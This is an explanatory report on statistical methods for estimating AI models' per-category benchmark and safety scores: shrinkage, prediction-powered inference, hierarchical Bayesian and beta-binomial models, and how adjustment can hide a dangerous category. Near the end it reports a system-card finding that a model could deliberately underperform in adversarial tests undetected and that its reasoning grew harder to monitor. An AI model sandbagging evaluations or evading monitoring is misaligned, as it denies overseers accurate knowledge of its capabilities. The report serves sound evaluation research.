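Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, combine the Fay-Herriot model with a correction for which questions happened to be in the sample. They tested it on 9,324 questions in 34 task types from five benchmarks, using data from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public record of thousands of models' results.

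The researchers tried to estimate the accuracy of Phi-4, a Microsoft model, on each task type from 10% of the questions, or about 27 per type. They had Phi-4's answers to all the questions, so they could measure the error of every method directly. They repeated the sampling 100 times.

The method starts with information about every question, including those that Phi-4 wasn't asked. The most useful information was a question's historical difficulty, which is the share of about 2,200 earlier models that answered it correctly. These models did not include Phi-4 or any version fine-tuned from it.

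The next step corrects each raw score for an unusually easy or hard sample:

corrected score = raw score + λ × (average of the earlier results on all the category's questions − their average on the sampled questions)

Suppose Phi-4 correctly answers 60% of the questions sampled from one task type. Earlier models averaged 55% on those questions but only 50% on the whole task type, so the sample was easier than the task type as a whole. With λ = 0.9, the corrected score is 60 + 0.9 × (50 − 55), or 55.5%.

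A regression of Phi-4's results on the earlier results, across all task types, sets λ. The basic form of prediction-powered inference, described earlier for language-model graders, always uses λ = 1, which can increase the error if the earlier results predict poorly. When Kawano and colleagues used the answers of a single earlier model, the basic form raised the typical error from .082 to about .105. The regression reduced λ to about a third and kept the error close to that of the raw scores.

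*Prediction-powered smoothing* then puts the corrected scores into a Fay-Herriot model. The feature for each task type is the average of the earlier results on all its questions, so a task type that earlier models scored poorly on gets a lower predicted score. The weight is calculated from the sampling variance of the corrected score, which is smaller than that of the raw score if the earlier results are informative. The researchers fitted the model with Bayesian methods, which average over plausible values of the leftover variance instead of relying on one estimate.

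The last step uses the benchmark's own hierarchy. It splits the leftover difference into a part shared by all task types in the same benchmark and a part specific to each:

true score = b₀ + b₁ × feature + benchmark effect + task-type effect

If Phi-4 does better than predicted on most of the mathematics task types, its estimates for the other task types in that benchmark also rise. If the benchmarks don't differ beyond what the feature explains, the estimated variance of the benchmark effect is small and this step changes the estimates little.

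The table shows the typical error, in percentage points, after each added step. It compares historical difficulty with the answers of two individual models, a mathematics specialist and a small general-purpose model.

| Method | Mathematics specialist | Small general model | Historical difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 8.2 | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| Shrinking toward a common mean | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
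| Correcting for the sample, then shrinking toward a common mean | 7.8 | 8.0 | 7.2 |
| Correcting for the sample, then shrinking toward a prediction | 7.5 | 7.1 | 6.1 |
| The same, with the benchmark hierarchy | 7.2 | 7.0 | 5.9 |

Using historical difficulty, the full method reduced the typical error from .082 to .059, a 47% reduction in mean squared error. Raw scores from twice as many questions had an error of .056, so the method reduced error almost as much as doubling the sample. Shrinking scores toward a common mean without any other information reduced mean squared error by only about 4%.

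The two single models predicted whether Phi-4 would answer a question correctly about equally well, with correlations of .31 and .33. But the general model's category averages were much more useful than the specialist's. The specialist did well on mathematics and poorly on following instructions, so its averages were misleading about Phi-4's profile. The hierarchy helped most with the specialist, because it could correct predictions that were too high or too low across a whole benchmark.

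An evaluator can't judge an auxiliary source only by how well it predicts individual answers. Kawano and colleagues propose a cross-validation score for choosing between methods and test it on user ratings from the PRISM dataset.

The correction for the sample requires a random sample from a known list of questions. If the developer in the running example has run every prompt in the suite, there are no unasked questions to correct for. To use the correction, the developer would need a much larger pool of realistic requests that earlier models had answered.

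The Fay-Herriot step doesn't require such a pool. With historical difficulty as the feature and no correction for the sample, it reduced the typical error from 8.2 to 6.7 points. A developer who has only category averages from earlier models could still get much of the benefit, provided those models have similar strengths and weaknesses to the new one.

### When shrinking toward a common mean is enough

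Simple pooling, which shrinks every category toward the model's average, removed about 4% of the mean squared error in Kawano and colleagues' study. Fogliato and colleagues' method came close to simple pooling and removed about 30%. The weight formula may explain this difference, because the benefit depends on how the spread of the true scores compares with the noise. Fogliato and colleagues also observe that predictions which hardly vary between tasks work only if a model performs similarly on all of them.

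*Prediction-Powered Adaptive Shrinkage Estimation* (Li and Ignatiadis, 2025) separates the gains from reducing noise, shrinking toward a common value and shrinking toward a prediction. A prediction that has correlation r with the true scores leaves (1 − r²) × A of the between-category variance A unexplained. The table applies the paper's formulas to two suites. The safety suite is the running example, with true rates that vary by 4 points. The capability suite has an average accuracy of 60%, true scores that vary by 25 points, and 27 questions per category. Both predictions have a correlation of .8 with the true scores.

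| Method | Typical error, safety suite (points) | Typical error, capability suite (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 6.7 | 8.1 |
| Shrinking toward a common mean | 3.4 | 7.7 |
| Shrinking toward a prediction | 2.3 | 7.1 |
| Halving the noise variance, without shrinkage | 4.7 | 5.7 |
| Halving the noise variance and shrinking toward a prediction | 2.1 | 5.4 |

In the capability suite, the weight for simple pooling is .90, so pooling can remove only about 10% of the mean squared error. True scores vary too widely across categories for the common mean to be a good guide to a category's score. Reducing the noise by adding questions or correcting for the sample helps much more.

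Simple pooling works far better in the safety suite, but it removes 74% of each category score's difference from the average. A developer who wants both accuracy and detail needs either more prompts or a prediction that differs between categories.

An evaluator should therefore estimate the weight before deciding whether to pool. If the weight is near 1, simple pooling is hardly worth the risk of getting the weight wrong, as the BIG-bench result shows. If it is low, the adjusted scores will mostly repeat the model's average. With only a dozen categories, the estimated weight may also be too uncertain to rely on.

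Both studies of language models used question-answering and other capability tasks, where success rates are usually far from zero. Neither tested harmful-response rates of a few percent in categories of 10 or 20 prompts, where the normal approximation behind the weight is least accurate. The large gain in the safety column is therefore theoretical, and nobody has yet confirmed it on real safety results.

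## Hierarchical models of item-level results

The methods in the last two sections average the items in each category, then adjust the averages. A *hierarchical* or *multilevel* model starts from the individual results, such as whether one AI model gave a harmful response to one prompt. It doesn't need the normal approximation, which works poorly for small counts. It can also use an AI model's results in other categories together with other AI models' results in the same category.

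### The parts of the model

The model works with *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p). A rate of 50% has log-odds of 0, 10% has −2.2 and 90% has 2.2. Adding effects together on this scale can never produce a rate below 0% or above 100%. For one model's response to one prompt,

log-odds of a harmful response = overall level + model effect + category effect + model-by-category interaction + item effect

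The model effect is how harmful a model is overall, and the category effect is how hard a category's prompts are for models in general to refuse. The interaction is specific to one model in one category, such as a weakness on fraud that other models don't share. The item effect is how hard a prompt is to refuse compared with others in its category.

Each kind of effect has its own normal distribution with mean zero, and the fit estimates the four standard deviations together with the effects. If models have similar profiles, the estimated standard deviation of the interactions is small and the fit shrinks each interaction strongly toward zero.

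In the earlier example, one method moved a model's score of 25% down toward its own average of 10%, and another moved it up toward the 40% that other models averaged in that category. A hierarchical model uses both averages. If the other models average 15% over the whole suite, the expected log-odds for this model in this category are about −2.2 + (−0.4 + 1.7) = −0.9, or a rate of roughly 30%. The score of 25% is therefore slightly lower than expected.

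Estimating the item effects requires several models or repeated runs. With one response per prompt from a single model, an evaluator can't tell a hard prompt from an unlucky response. Converting the results from log-odds back to rates also requires averaging over the item effects. If the typical prompt in a category has a 10% chance of a harmful response and the item effects have a standard deviation of 2 on the log-odds scale, the average rate over all prompts is about 20%, because the hardest prompts raise the average. An evaluator who skipped the averaging would report 10%.

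### Why the interaction matters

Without the interaction, the model is *additive* and assumes that all systems have the same profile of strong and weak categories. Suppose two systems each answer 100 fraud prompts and 100 self-harm prompts.

| Harmful-response rate | Fraud | Self-harm | Both categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 30% | 10% | 20% |
| Model B | 10% | 30% | 20% |
| Average of the two | 20% | 20% | 20% |

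The models have the same total, and so do the categories, so the model and category effects are all zero. The additive fit gives 20% in all four cells. Model A's raw fraud score exceeds the developer's limit of 20%, but its fitted score is within it.

The same distortion can occur when the two profiles aren't mirror images. Suppose ten models have a rate of 10% in both categories, and an eleventh has 10% on fraud and 40% on self-harm. The additive fit gives the eleventh model 22% on fraud and 28% on self-harm. It attributes most of the model's weakness on self-harm to general harmfulness, so it understates the self-harm rate and overstates the fraud rate.

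Adding the interaction allows the difference to remain in the fitted estimates, but how much remains depends on the standard deviation of the interactions. The next table gives the most probable fraud rate for model A if that standard deviation is known.

| Standard deviation of the interactions (log-odds) | 20 prompts per category | 100 prompts per category |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (additive model) | 20.0% | 20.0% |
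| 0.1 | 20.3% | 21.4% |
| 0.5 | 24.4% | 27.9% |
| 1.0 | 27.5% | 29.4% |
| No shrinkage | 30.0% | 30.0% |

Two models and two categories provide almost no information about this standard deviation, so an evaluator needs either results from more models and categories or a good reason for the value they assume.

Results on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning in 14 subjects, suggest that real models differ in their profiles. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared models with neighbouring ranks in the top ten, question by question. For three of these pairs, the differences clustered clearly by subject. Two models with the same profile would show very little of this clustering.

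### HiBayES

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, has built a framework and software package for such models. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes it and applies it to three sets of results. The package fits the models with Bayesian methods. Before seeing the data, the evaluator states a *prior*, a distribution of plausible values for each quantity. The software combines the prior with the results to give an updated distribution, the *posterior*. The posterior provides an estimate and a 95% *credible interval*, which contains the true value with 95% probability if the model and the prior are right.

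In the simplest analysis, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. The estimates were 47% for coding (interval 44% to 49%) and 84% for reasoning (83% to 85%). The overall estimate fell midway between the two, which is also what a simple average of the category scores would give. The average over all questions is higher, about 78%, because most of the questions test reasoning. That figure is correct if every question should count equally, though Luettgau and colleagues describe it as an overestimate.

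They also report that ordinary standard errors are much narrower than the model's intervals, but this compares one standard error with a 95% interval. Ordinary 95% intervals are 44% to 50% for coding and 83% to 85% for reasoning, nearly the same as the hierarchical model's. With more than a thousand questions in each category, a hierarchical model adds little.

The next analysis compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o on two coding and two reasoning benchmarks, each with 257 to 3,498 questions. GPT-4o scored higher on DS-1000, a coding benchmark (47% to 53%, against 34% to 40% for Claude), and on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions (80% to 83%, against 75% to 78%). Ordinary t-tests showed the same two differences.

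The statistical model in this analysis gives each system its own category effects, so profiles can differ, but it has no category effects shared across systems. It therefore shrinks a system's coding score toward that system's own average, even if every other system also scores low on the coding questions. Adding shared category effects would let the model use the other systems' coding results when estimating that score.

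The last analysis used GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for AI agents, with about ten attempts per task and 11,650 results in total. It covered four AI models, two of them at several levels of reasoning effort. More effort helped o3-mini on easy, medium and hard tasks, but helped o1 only on easy and medium ones. On most tasks, an AI model succeeded either every time or never. A version of the statistical model that allowed for this pattern predicted the data better than one that didn't.

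Luettgau and colleagues recommend the framework for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points, but none of their category scores was based on so few. Their rule for comparing two models can also mislead when categories are small, because it treats the models as equivalent if one model's interval lies inside the other's. Suppose one model gives 5 harmful responses in 20 (interval 11% to 47%) and another gives 50 in 250 (about 15% to 25%). The rule would call them equivalent, although the first model's true rate could be 45%. It is better to check how much of the posterior distribution of the difference in rates lies within a margin chosen in advance.

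### Comparison with the bootstrap

An evaluator can also account for nested data with the *cluster bootstrap*, which resamples whole clusters and which Qiu tried on the maths templates. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) compares it with the *hierarchical bootstrap*, which resamples clusters and then resamples within them. The hierarchical bootstrap usually gives wider intervals.

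*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* (ICML 2026) compared ordinary confidence intervals, a bootstrap of individual items, the cluster bootstrap and hierarchical Bayesian models. It tested them on question-answering benchmarks and on an agentic benchmark, where it also varied the amount of data. The first two methods, which ignore the structure of the data, gave biased estimates and could suggest differences between models that weren't there. The cluster bootstrap accounted for the structure, but its estimates changed substantially with the amount of data. The hierarchical models' estimates of the effect of reasoning effort were four times less sensitive to the amount of data.

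Stability is useful, but shrinkage produces some of it automatically. An estimate that never moved from its prior would be perfectly stable and could still be wrong. The researchers also built their models into the HiBayES package to encourage people to use it, so the study isn't an independent test.

Resampling worked better in *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026), which simulated evaluations of agents that operate a computer, using success rates from real tests. When the bootstrap resampled only the repeated attempts, its 95% intervals contained the true suite score 17% of the time. Also resampling the environments' configurations raised this coverage to 56%, and adding the scenarios raised it to 95%.

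The two studies measured different things, and the second concerns a whole suite. A bootstrap that resamples at every level seems to be enough for the suite's total score. However, the bootstrap does not share information between categories, so it can't make the score for a 20-prompt category more accurate.

### Beta-binomial models

A *beta-binomial* model uses rates directly instead of log-odds. It assumes that a model's true category rates come from a beta distribution, which lies between 0 and 1 and has two parameters, α and β. With h harmful responses to n prompts, the adjusted score is

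adjusted score = (α + h) / (α + β + n)

The distribution has the same effect as adding α + β earlier responses to each category, α of them harmful. In the running example, an average of 10% and a standard deviation of 4 points correspond to adding about 55 responses, 5.5 of them harmful. The category with 5 harmful responses out of 20 then gets an estimate of (5 + 5.5) / (20 + 55), or 14.0%, almost exactly the 13.9% from the shrinkage weight in the previous section.

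Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton (2024), in *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, fit a beta distribution to each model's accuracies across the tasks of an image benchmark. Each model has its own α and β, so the method allows models to have different profiles but doesn't use the fact that some tasks are harder for all models.

A simulation of two models on three tasks of 200, 10,000 and 20,000 questions illustrates the value of prior information. The models are equally accurate on the two large tasks. On the small one, model A gets 100 questions right and model B gets 115, while their true accuracies are 50% and 52.5%. A bootstrap interval for A's average minus B's runs from −5.9 to 1.0 points, so it doesn't establish which model is better. The hierarchical model's interval is −2.1 to −0.3 points, which correctly favours B.

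But the prior already favoured B. It was equivalent to about 4,000 earlier answers per model, with 50% correct for A and 52.5% for B. If both models get the prior that A had, the interval runs from about −1.0 to 0.8 points and the result is inconclusive again. The small task's 200 questions had little influence on the original conclusion. Anyone who reports a result like this should also report the result with the same prior for both models.

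A beta distribution can also describe the prompts within a category, which is useful when repeated runs vary more than a single success rate would produce (*overdispersion*). *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, a 2026 workshop paper by Buran and Čadek, starts from a model that contains only an agent's ability and each task's difficulty. Allowing for overdispersion made the model fit much better on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and Toolathlon, a benchmark for agents. The ranking of the agents hardly changed (correlation of at least .995), but standard methods had substantially understated the uncertainty. The model has no interaction, so it measures overall ability and can't detect a weakness in one category.

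### Few attempts per prompt

Safety tests often measure whether any of many attempts succeeds, because an attacker can keep trying. Results from a small number of runs are misleading here. If a prompt has a 5% chance of producing a harmful response, five runs will produce none 77% of the time. An evaluator who used that observed rate of zero would predict no harmful responses in 60 attempts, when the true chance of at least one is 95%.

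*Few Trials, Many Metrics* (Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita, 2026) estimates the distribution of success rates across tasks instead of the rate for each task. It uses a mixture of one to four beta distributions, which can describe a benchmark where a model nearly always solves some tasks and almost never solves others. The distribution then gives the chance of at least one success, or of success every time, for any number of attempts.

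The data covered 104 combinations of a model and a benchmark, each with 80 attempts per task. The method was fitted to five attempts per task and used to predict results over 60 attempts, with the full 80 as the reference. The table shows the average error, in percentage points, for a combination of two measures: success on all 60 attempts, and the chance of at least one success averaged over every number of attempts from 1 to 60.

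| Data | Tasks | Using each task's observed rate | Beta mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace (competition mathematics) | 30 | 12.9 | 4.8 |
| Math (competition mathematics) | 30 to 53 | 14.8 | 6.6 |
| GPQA (graduate-level questions) | 3,600 | 13.7 | 1.4 |

On the graduate-level questions, a single beta distribution was enough in every fit, so the gain came from pooling the tasks and not from the mixture. When each task had at least as many attempts as the measure required, a direct calculation was more accurate, and Tironi and colleagues recommend it in that case.

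The method gives imprecise estimates for small categories. With 30 tasks and five attempts each, its 95% intervals were 25 to 30 points wide. It also fits one distribution to the whole set of tasks, so a developer who wants to estimate a 20-prompt hazard category would need to add a level that links the categories. All the tasks in the study test reasoning, so the method's accuracy for rare harmful responses is unknown.

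### Priors on the variance with few categories

With only five to twelve categories, the between-category variance is very uncertain, as in the running example. A common shortcut is still to estimate it once and then treat it as known. *Small Area Shrinkage Estimation* (2012) explains that intervals that ignore the uncertainty in such estimates cover the true value less often than stated. In the simulations in *A second-order efficient empirical Bayes confidence interval* (2014), several standard methods fell far short of their stated coverage. If the estimated variance of the interaction is zero, the model also becomes additive and has the problems described above.

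A Bayesian fit avoids this by averaging over many possible values, but the prior then determines which values count most. In their analyses of question-answering benchmarks, Luettgau and colleagues use a *half-normal* prior (the positive half of a normal distribution) with a scale of 0.1 for the standard deviation between domains. This puts a 95% probability on values below about 0.2 in log-odds, which for rates around 10% corresponds to a standard deviation in the true category rates of less than about 1.8 percentage points.

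They call their priors mildly informative. The prior had little influence on their estimates because they had thousands of questions. The estimates for coding and reasoning stayed close to the raw scores, even though the two categories differed by 1.8 in log-odds, far more than the prior suggests. In a suite with 20 prompts per category, the same prior would almost entirely determine the result. The table applies different scales to the running example's twelve counts from the previous section. For simplicity, it uses the normal approximation and treats the model's average of 10% as known.

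| Scale of the half-normal prior (log-odds) | Adjusted rate for 5 of 20 | Probability that the true rate is above 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.3% | less than 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 12.9% | 6% |
| 1.0 | 14.0% | 12% |
| Flat prior | 14.5% | 15% |

The adjusted rate stays below the 20% limit with every prior. But the developer might accept a risk of less than 0.1% and investigate a risk of 12%, and it can't tell from these 240 responses which figure is right.

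A prior that looks vague can be even stronger. Longjohn and colleagues give α and β exponential priors with a mean of 10,000 each, to allow a wide range of values. This is like adding about 20,000 earlier responses to a 20-prompt category, which would move the developer's 25% almost all the way to the model's average. Their image benchmark has far larger test sets, so the same prior distorts its results less.

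The developer can catch such problems before looking at the results by simulating category rates from the prior. If the simulated rates almost never differ by more than a few points, but the developer thinks a 15-point gap is possible, the prior is too narrow. Luettgau and colleagues recommend this check. After fitting the model, the developer should refit it with at least one narrower and one wider prior, and report the range of results if the choice of prior changes a decision. The usual diagnostics for Bayesian software only test whether the calculation has converged, so they won't reveal an unsuitable prior.

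Results from earlier models on the same suite are the best basis for choosing the prior's scale. If twelve category rates varied by 4 points around 10% for previous versions, a scale near 0.4 or 0.5 is easier to defend than 0.1 or a flat prior. A normal distribution for the category effects still assumes that extreme categories are rare, and heavy-tailed distributions relax that assumption.

### Rates near 0% or 100%

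A category with no harmful responses has observed log-odds of minus infinity, so an ordinary logistic regression with a separate effect for that category can't produce a finite estimate. A hierarchical model can, because it also uses data from the other categories. *The Price of Thinking* (2026) notes that bootstrapping the items, by contrast, can't produce an event that no observed item contains, so the interval has zero width. The study therefore reports the raw counts next to such results and doesn't treat the interval as an upper limit.

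When every category's rate is near zero, a hierarchical model's estimate depends on the prior for the overall level. Luettgau and colleagues centre that prior on 50%, with a standard deviation of about 1 in log-odds. This is reasonable for many capability tests, but a true rate of 1% is more than four standard deviations from the centre. If none of 240 prompts produced a harmful response, the model would estimate a rate of about 1.5%, above the exact 95% upper bound of 1.2%. A developer who expects rates of 1% or less needs a prior centred much lower, and should also report the exact bound, since it doesn't depend on a prior.

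The same problem occurs in reverse on easy capability tests, where nearly every answer is right. In both cases, the interactions are also hard to estimate. If two models have true harmful-response rates of 0.5% and 2% in a category and each gets 20 prompts, there is about a 60% chance that neither gives a harmful response. The hierarchical model would then give them nearly the same score in that category if they are otherwise similar, and only more prompts could separate them.

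## When adjustment hides differences that must be reported

The adjustments in the last three sections lower the average error across many scores. A safety limit applies to each category separately, so a developer also needs to know the size of the error in the category with the highest harmful-response rate. Shrinkage can raise that error while lowering the average.

### Lower average error, higher error in the worst category

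The developer in the running example has twelve categories of 20 prompts, an average rate of 10% and a shrinkage weight of .26. If a category's true rate is p, its adjusted score has a mean squared error of

w² × p(1 − p) / 20 + (1 − w)² × (p − 0.10)²

This is the earlier error formula applied to a single category. The first term is the remaining noise, and the second is the squared bias. A raw score has no such bias, so its mean squared error is p(1 − p) / 20.

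| True rate | Mean squared error, raw | Mean squared error, adjusted | Typical error, raw (points) | Typical error, adjusted (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | .0024 | .0015 | 4.9 | 3.9 |
| 10% | .0045 | .0003 | 6.7 | 1.8 |
| 15% | .0064 | .0018 | 8.0 | 4.2 |
| 20% | .0080 | .0060 | 8.9 | 7.7 |
| 25% | .0094 | .0129 | 9.7 | 11.4 |
| 30% | .0105 | .0225 | 10.2 | 15.0 |

For a category with a true rate of 25%, shrinkage removes most of the noise but makes the score about 11 points too low on average. The adjusted score is more accurate than the raw score only when the true rate is between about 4% and 22%. If the true rates vary around 10% with a standard deviation of 4 points, nearly every category is in that range, so shrinkage lowers the average error.

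One exceptional category barely changes that average. Suppose eleven categories have a true rate of 8.6% and the twelfth has 25%. Shrinkage lowers the total squared error across all twelve by about two thirds, but makes the estimate for the twelfth worse. The between-category variance doesn't reveal the exceptional category either, because these true rates have a standard deviation of 4.5 points, close to the 4 points used to calculate the weight of .26.

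Fogliato and colleagues found lower average errors with this kind of adjustment, but they warn that an evaluator who cares about only some of the groups shouldn't aim for the lowest average error over all of them. The coverage of their intervals holds only on average, and they caution that using the intervals to test a claim about one group can lead to unsupported conclusions.

In the running example, a simple 95% interval around the adjusted score extends 6.7 points on either side. It almost always contains a category's true rate when that rate is 10%, but does so in only about 4% of evaluations when the rate is 25%. With eleven categories at 10% and one at 25%, average coverage across the twelve would still be 92%.

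### A 20% alarm

Suppose the developer investigates any category that scores 20% or higher. This threshold is slightly stricter than the earlier limit, which allowed a score of exactly 20%. The table shows how often each rule flags a category at different true rates.

| Rule | Harmful responses needed, out of 20 | Flags a category at 25% | Flags a category at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score of 20% or more | 4 | 77% | 13% |
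| Raw score above 20% | 5 | 59% | 4% |
| Adjusted score of 20% or more | 10 | 1% | less than 0.001% |

An adjusted score reaches 20% only if half of the responses in the category are harmful. A developer who switched from raw to adjusted scores and kept the same alarm threshold would therefore almost never notice a category with a true rate of 25%.

Raw scores instead produce too many false alarms. If eleven categories each have a true rate of 10%, at least one will set off the alarm in about 79% of evaluations, so the developer would often investigate categories that are no worse than the rest.

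Much of this difference comes from using the same alarm level for both kinds of score. When all categories have the same number of prompts, shrinkage doesn't change their order, so an alarm at 12.6% on the adjusted scores would flag the same categories as an alarm at 20% on the raw ones. But the matching level changes whenever the model's average or the weight changes, and no single level works when categories have different sizes. Readers would also struggle to see why a limit of 20% triggers an investigation at 12.6%.

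### Which mistake costs more

The choice of alarm depends on how harmful a missed violation would be compared with a false alarm. A false alarm may require a few days of work and some new prompts. It can also lead the developer to train the model to refuse too many fraud-related requests, including harmless ones. A missed violation can mean releasing a model that helps with a quarter of the fraud requests it receives.

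The beta-binomial model from the previous section puts the true rate for 5 harmful responses in 20 at about 14%, with a probability of about 8% that it is above 20%. At that probability, the developer should investigate if missing a violation would be more than about twelve times as bad as a false alarm. For a severe hazard, that threshold seems easy to meet. For a category such as mild profanity, the developer might reasonably decide not to investigate.

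So even a well-founded estimate of 14% isn't enough to decide whether the category needs attention. The adjusted score alone doesn't show how likely the rate is to be high or how much harm missing a high rate would do, and the decision depends on both.

The 8% also depends on the assumed spread of true rates, under which only about 2% of categories have a true rate above 20%. If serious weaknesses are more common than that, the 8% is too low. The developer has only twelve scores, too few to estimate how often such rare cases occur.

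### Safety decisions apply to separate domains

AI developers already make some of their most important release decisions one domain at a time. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on capabilities that could cause severe harm, tracks three areas: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model can reach a high level in one without reaching it in the others.

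OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes the company's first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI had placed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at the lower High level. The new level led to specific precautions, such as stricter isolation, encryption of the model's stored versions, and monitoring of all the model's tool use. OpenAI could not have determined which precautions to take from a single capability score averaged over cybersecurity and the other two areas.

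OpenAI also defines the Critical level without using averages. A model meets the definition if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. Meeting one condition is enough, even if the model performs poorly on the other.

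OpenAI also began to treat Astra as a possible Critical model in August 2026, when it concluded from test results and expert assessments that it could not rule out Critical capabilities. Under that standard, uncertainty is a reason to take precautions, and shrinkage would make the uncertainty look smaller. In the running example, 5 harmful responses in 20 give a raw interval of 11% to 47%, so a rate of 40% can't be ruled out. The interval around the adjusted score runs from about 7% to 21%, which would rule out that rate. The extra certainty comes entirely from assuming that the other categories are a guide to this one.

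The mathematical case for pooling is also weaker with only three tracked areas, because the James-Stein guarantee for shrinking scores toward their own average applies only when there are at least four.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 also assesses risks separately, covering chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research, and high-stakes misalignment, meaning the risk that the model acts against its developer's intentions. For a later model, Anthropic made different decisions for different domains and released two forms. Claude Fable 5 is for general use and has safeguards that block tasks in high-risk areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 lacks the relevant safeguards and is available only to a few trusted partners. An evaluator who shrank each form's biology score toward that form's overall average would hide part of the difference the safeguards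 create.

Smaller differences between versions matter too. On tests that combine images with disallowed requests, OpenAI reports that Astra generally did better than GPT-5.6 Sol but did worse on hate, by an amount that was not statistically significant. Readers can see both the decline and its uncertainty, whereas an adjusted score could have shown an improvement. For example, suppose a new version improves by 5 points on average but gets 10 points worse in one category. With the weight of .20 from the earlier comparison of two versions, the adjusted change in that category is 5 + .20 × (−15), an improvement of 2 points.

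The same card shows why a safety assessment can't rely on a good overall result alone. It reports that Astra is more robust to attacks and better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, but also that Astra's reasoning has become harder to monitor. In adversarial tests, Astra could deliberately underperform without being detected.

### Compressed spread

Adjusted scores differ less from one another than the true scores do. In the running example, the raw category rates have an expected standard deviation of about 8 points because noise adds to the true spread of 4 points. Multiplying their distances from the average by .26 leaves a standard deviation of about 2 points. In general,

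standard deviation of adjusted scores = √w × standard deviation of true scores

Adjusted scores therefore understate how much a model's performance varies across categories, while raw scores overstate it. The next table assumes that the true rates and the noise are both normally distributed.

| Twelve categories | Standard deviation (points) | Highest rate, on average | Share of categories above 15% |
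|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 7.8 | 22.7% | 26% |
| True rates | 4.0 | 16.5% | 11% |
| Adjusted scores | 2.0 | 13.3% | 1% |

Usually none of the adjusted scores is above 15%, although on average at least one of the twelve true rates is.

The two lower figures for the highest rate are both correct, but they describe different categories. The category with the highest score has an average true rate of 13.3%, which matches its adjusted score. The category that is actually worst is often a different one, and its true rate averages 16.5%. A developer who wants to know how bad the worst category could be should therefore not rely on the highest adjusted score.

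Compression also hides changes over time. Suppose all twelve categories have a true rate of 10%, and the next version's fraud rate rises to 25% while nothing else changes. If the weight stays at .26, the adjusted fraud score rises on average by only about 5 points instead of 15. The other eleven adjusted scores rise by about 0.9 points each because the model's average rose. A reader would see a slight worsening in every category instead of a large one in fraud.

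### When the other scores are a poor guide

Shrinkage toward a common average makes sense if most categories are fairly close to it. Suppose instead that six categories have a true rate of 2% and six have 18%. The average is again 10%, but no category is near it. The standard deviation is 8 points, which gives a weight of .59, and the adjusted scores average 5.3% in the low group and 14.7% in the high group. The typical error rises from 3.1 to 3.8 points for the low group. It falls from 8.6 to 6.0 points for the high group, but the adjusted scores there are now more than 3 points below the true rate on average.

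A suite could have this pattern if it mixed requests that most models refuse with requests that most models answer, such as requests for legal advice. Shrinking the scores in each group toward that group's average would avoid the problem, provided the evaluator had a reason for the grouping before seeing the scores.

Unequal numbers of prompts create another distortion, because adjustment shrinks the estimates for small categories more. The table shows how the adjusted estimate for a category with a true rate of 25% changes with the number of prompts.

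| Prompts in the category | Shrinkage weight | Average adjusted score | Raw score reaches 20% | Adjusted score reaches 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | .15 | 12.3% | 76% | less than 0.1% |
| 20 | .26 | 13.9% | 77% | 1% |
| 50 | .47 | 17.1% | 84% | 16% |
| 100 | .64 | 19.6% | 90% | 45% |
| 200 | .78 | 21.7% | 96% | 77% |

The adjusted score needs 200 prompts to flag this category as often as the raw score does with 20, although it would also raise far fewer false alarms. A category with ten prompts, like those in SORRY-Bench, would be flagged only if at least eight responses were harmful. The hazards with the fewest prompts would therefore tend to look the most typical. With a fixed alarm threshold for adjusted scores, a developer could make a weakness harder to detect by testing it with fewer prompts, so a developer under pressure to pass has less reason to write more.

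Weights estimated from a table of models can also fail for a model unlike the others in it. Educational testing has a similar problem with unusual examinees. Category scores that add no information beyond the total score for the group as a whole may still be informative for some people, and earlier research had found this for particular demographic groups. Rios (2016), in *Identifying Examinees Who Possess Distinct and Reliable Subscores*, argues that whether to report someone's category scores should depend on that person's pattern of scores, not on characteristics such as gender or ethnicity.

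Such cases are difficult to identify reliably. Sinharay and colleagues describe a check that compares a person's true category score with the score predicted from their true total. They caution that estimates of this difference are likely to be unreliable on existing tests. With 20 prompts, it can also be hard to tell whether a model's unusual score reflects a real difference or chance.

A developer can train an AI model specifically to be better or worse in one category, so models can be unusual for a reason that rarely applies to examinees. Suppose the categories correlate .8 across the models in the table, so that augmentation puts a weight of only .10 on a category's difference from the model's own average. A new model then gives a harmful response to all 20 fraud prompts and to 10% of the others. Its adjusted fraud rate is about 25%, down from 100%. In the two-category example, adjustment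 similarly turned a very poor score into an average one.

Adjusting a single model's scores provides some protection in this extreme case, because a fraud score of 100% greatly increases the estimated between-category variance. The weight rises to about .89, and the adjusted rate is 91%. Weights from a table of many models hardly change when one unusual model is added. But even a single-model adjustment doesn't protect a category at 25%, as the running example shows.

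Special training, or the lack of it, can also make the adjusted score too high. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports gains in areas such as agentic coding and computer use. The blogger thezvi writes in *Claude Opus 5* that the model is less impressive at offensive cybersecurity and in biology, partly because Anthropic avoided relevant training. If coding and cybersecurity scores usually rise together, augmentation would use the strong coding results to raise the estimate for cybersecurity. A hierarchical model that omits the interaction would produce the same kind of error.

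### Do adjusted scores still measure the category?

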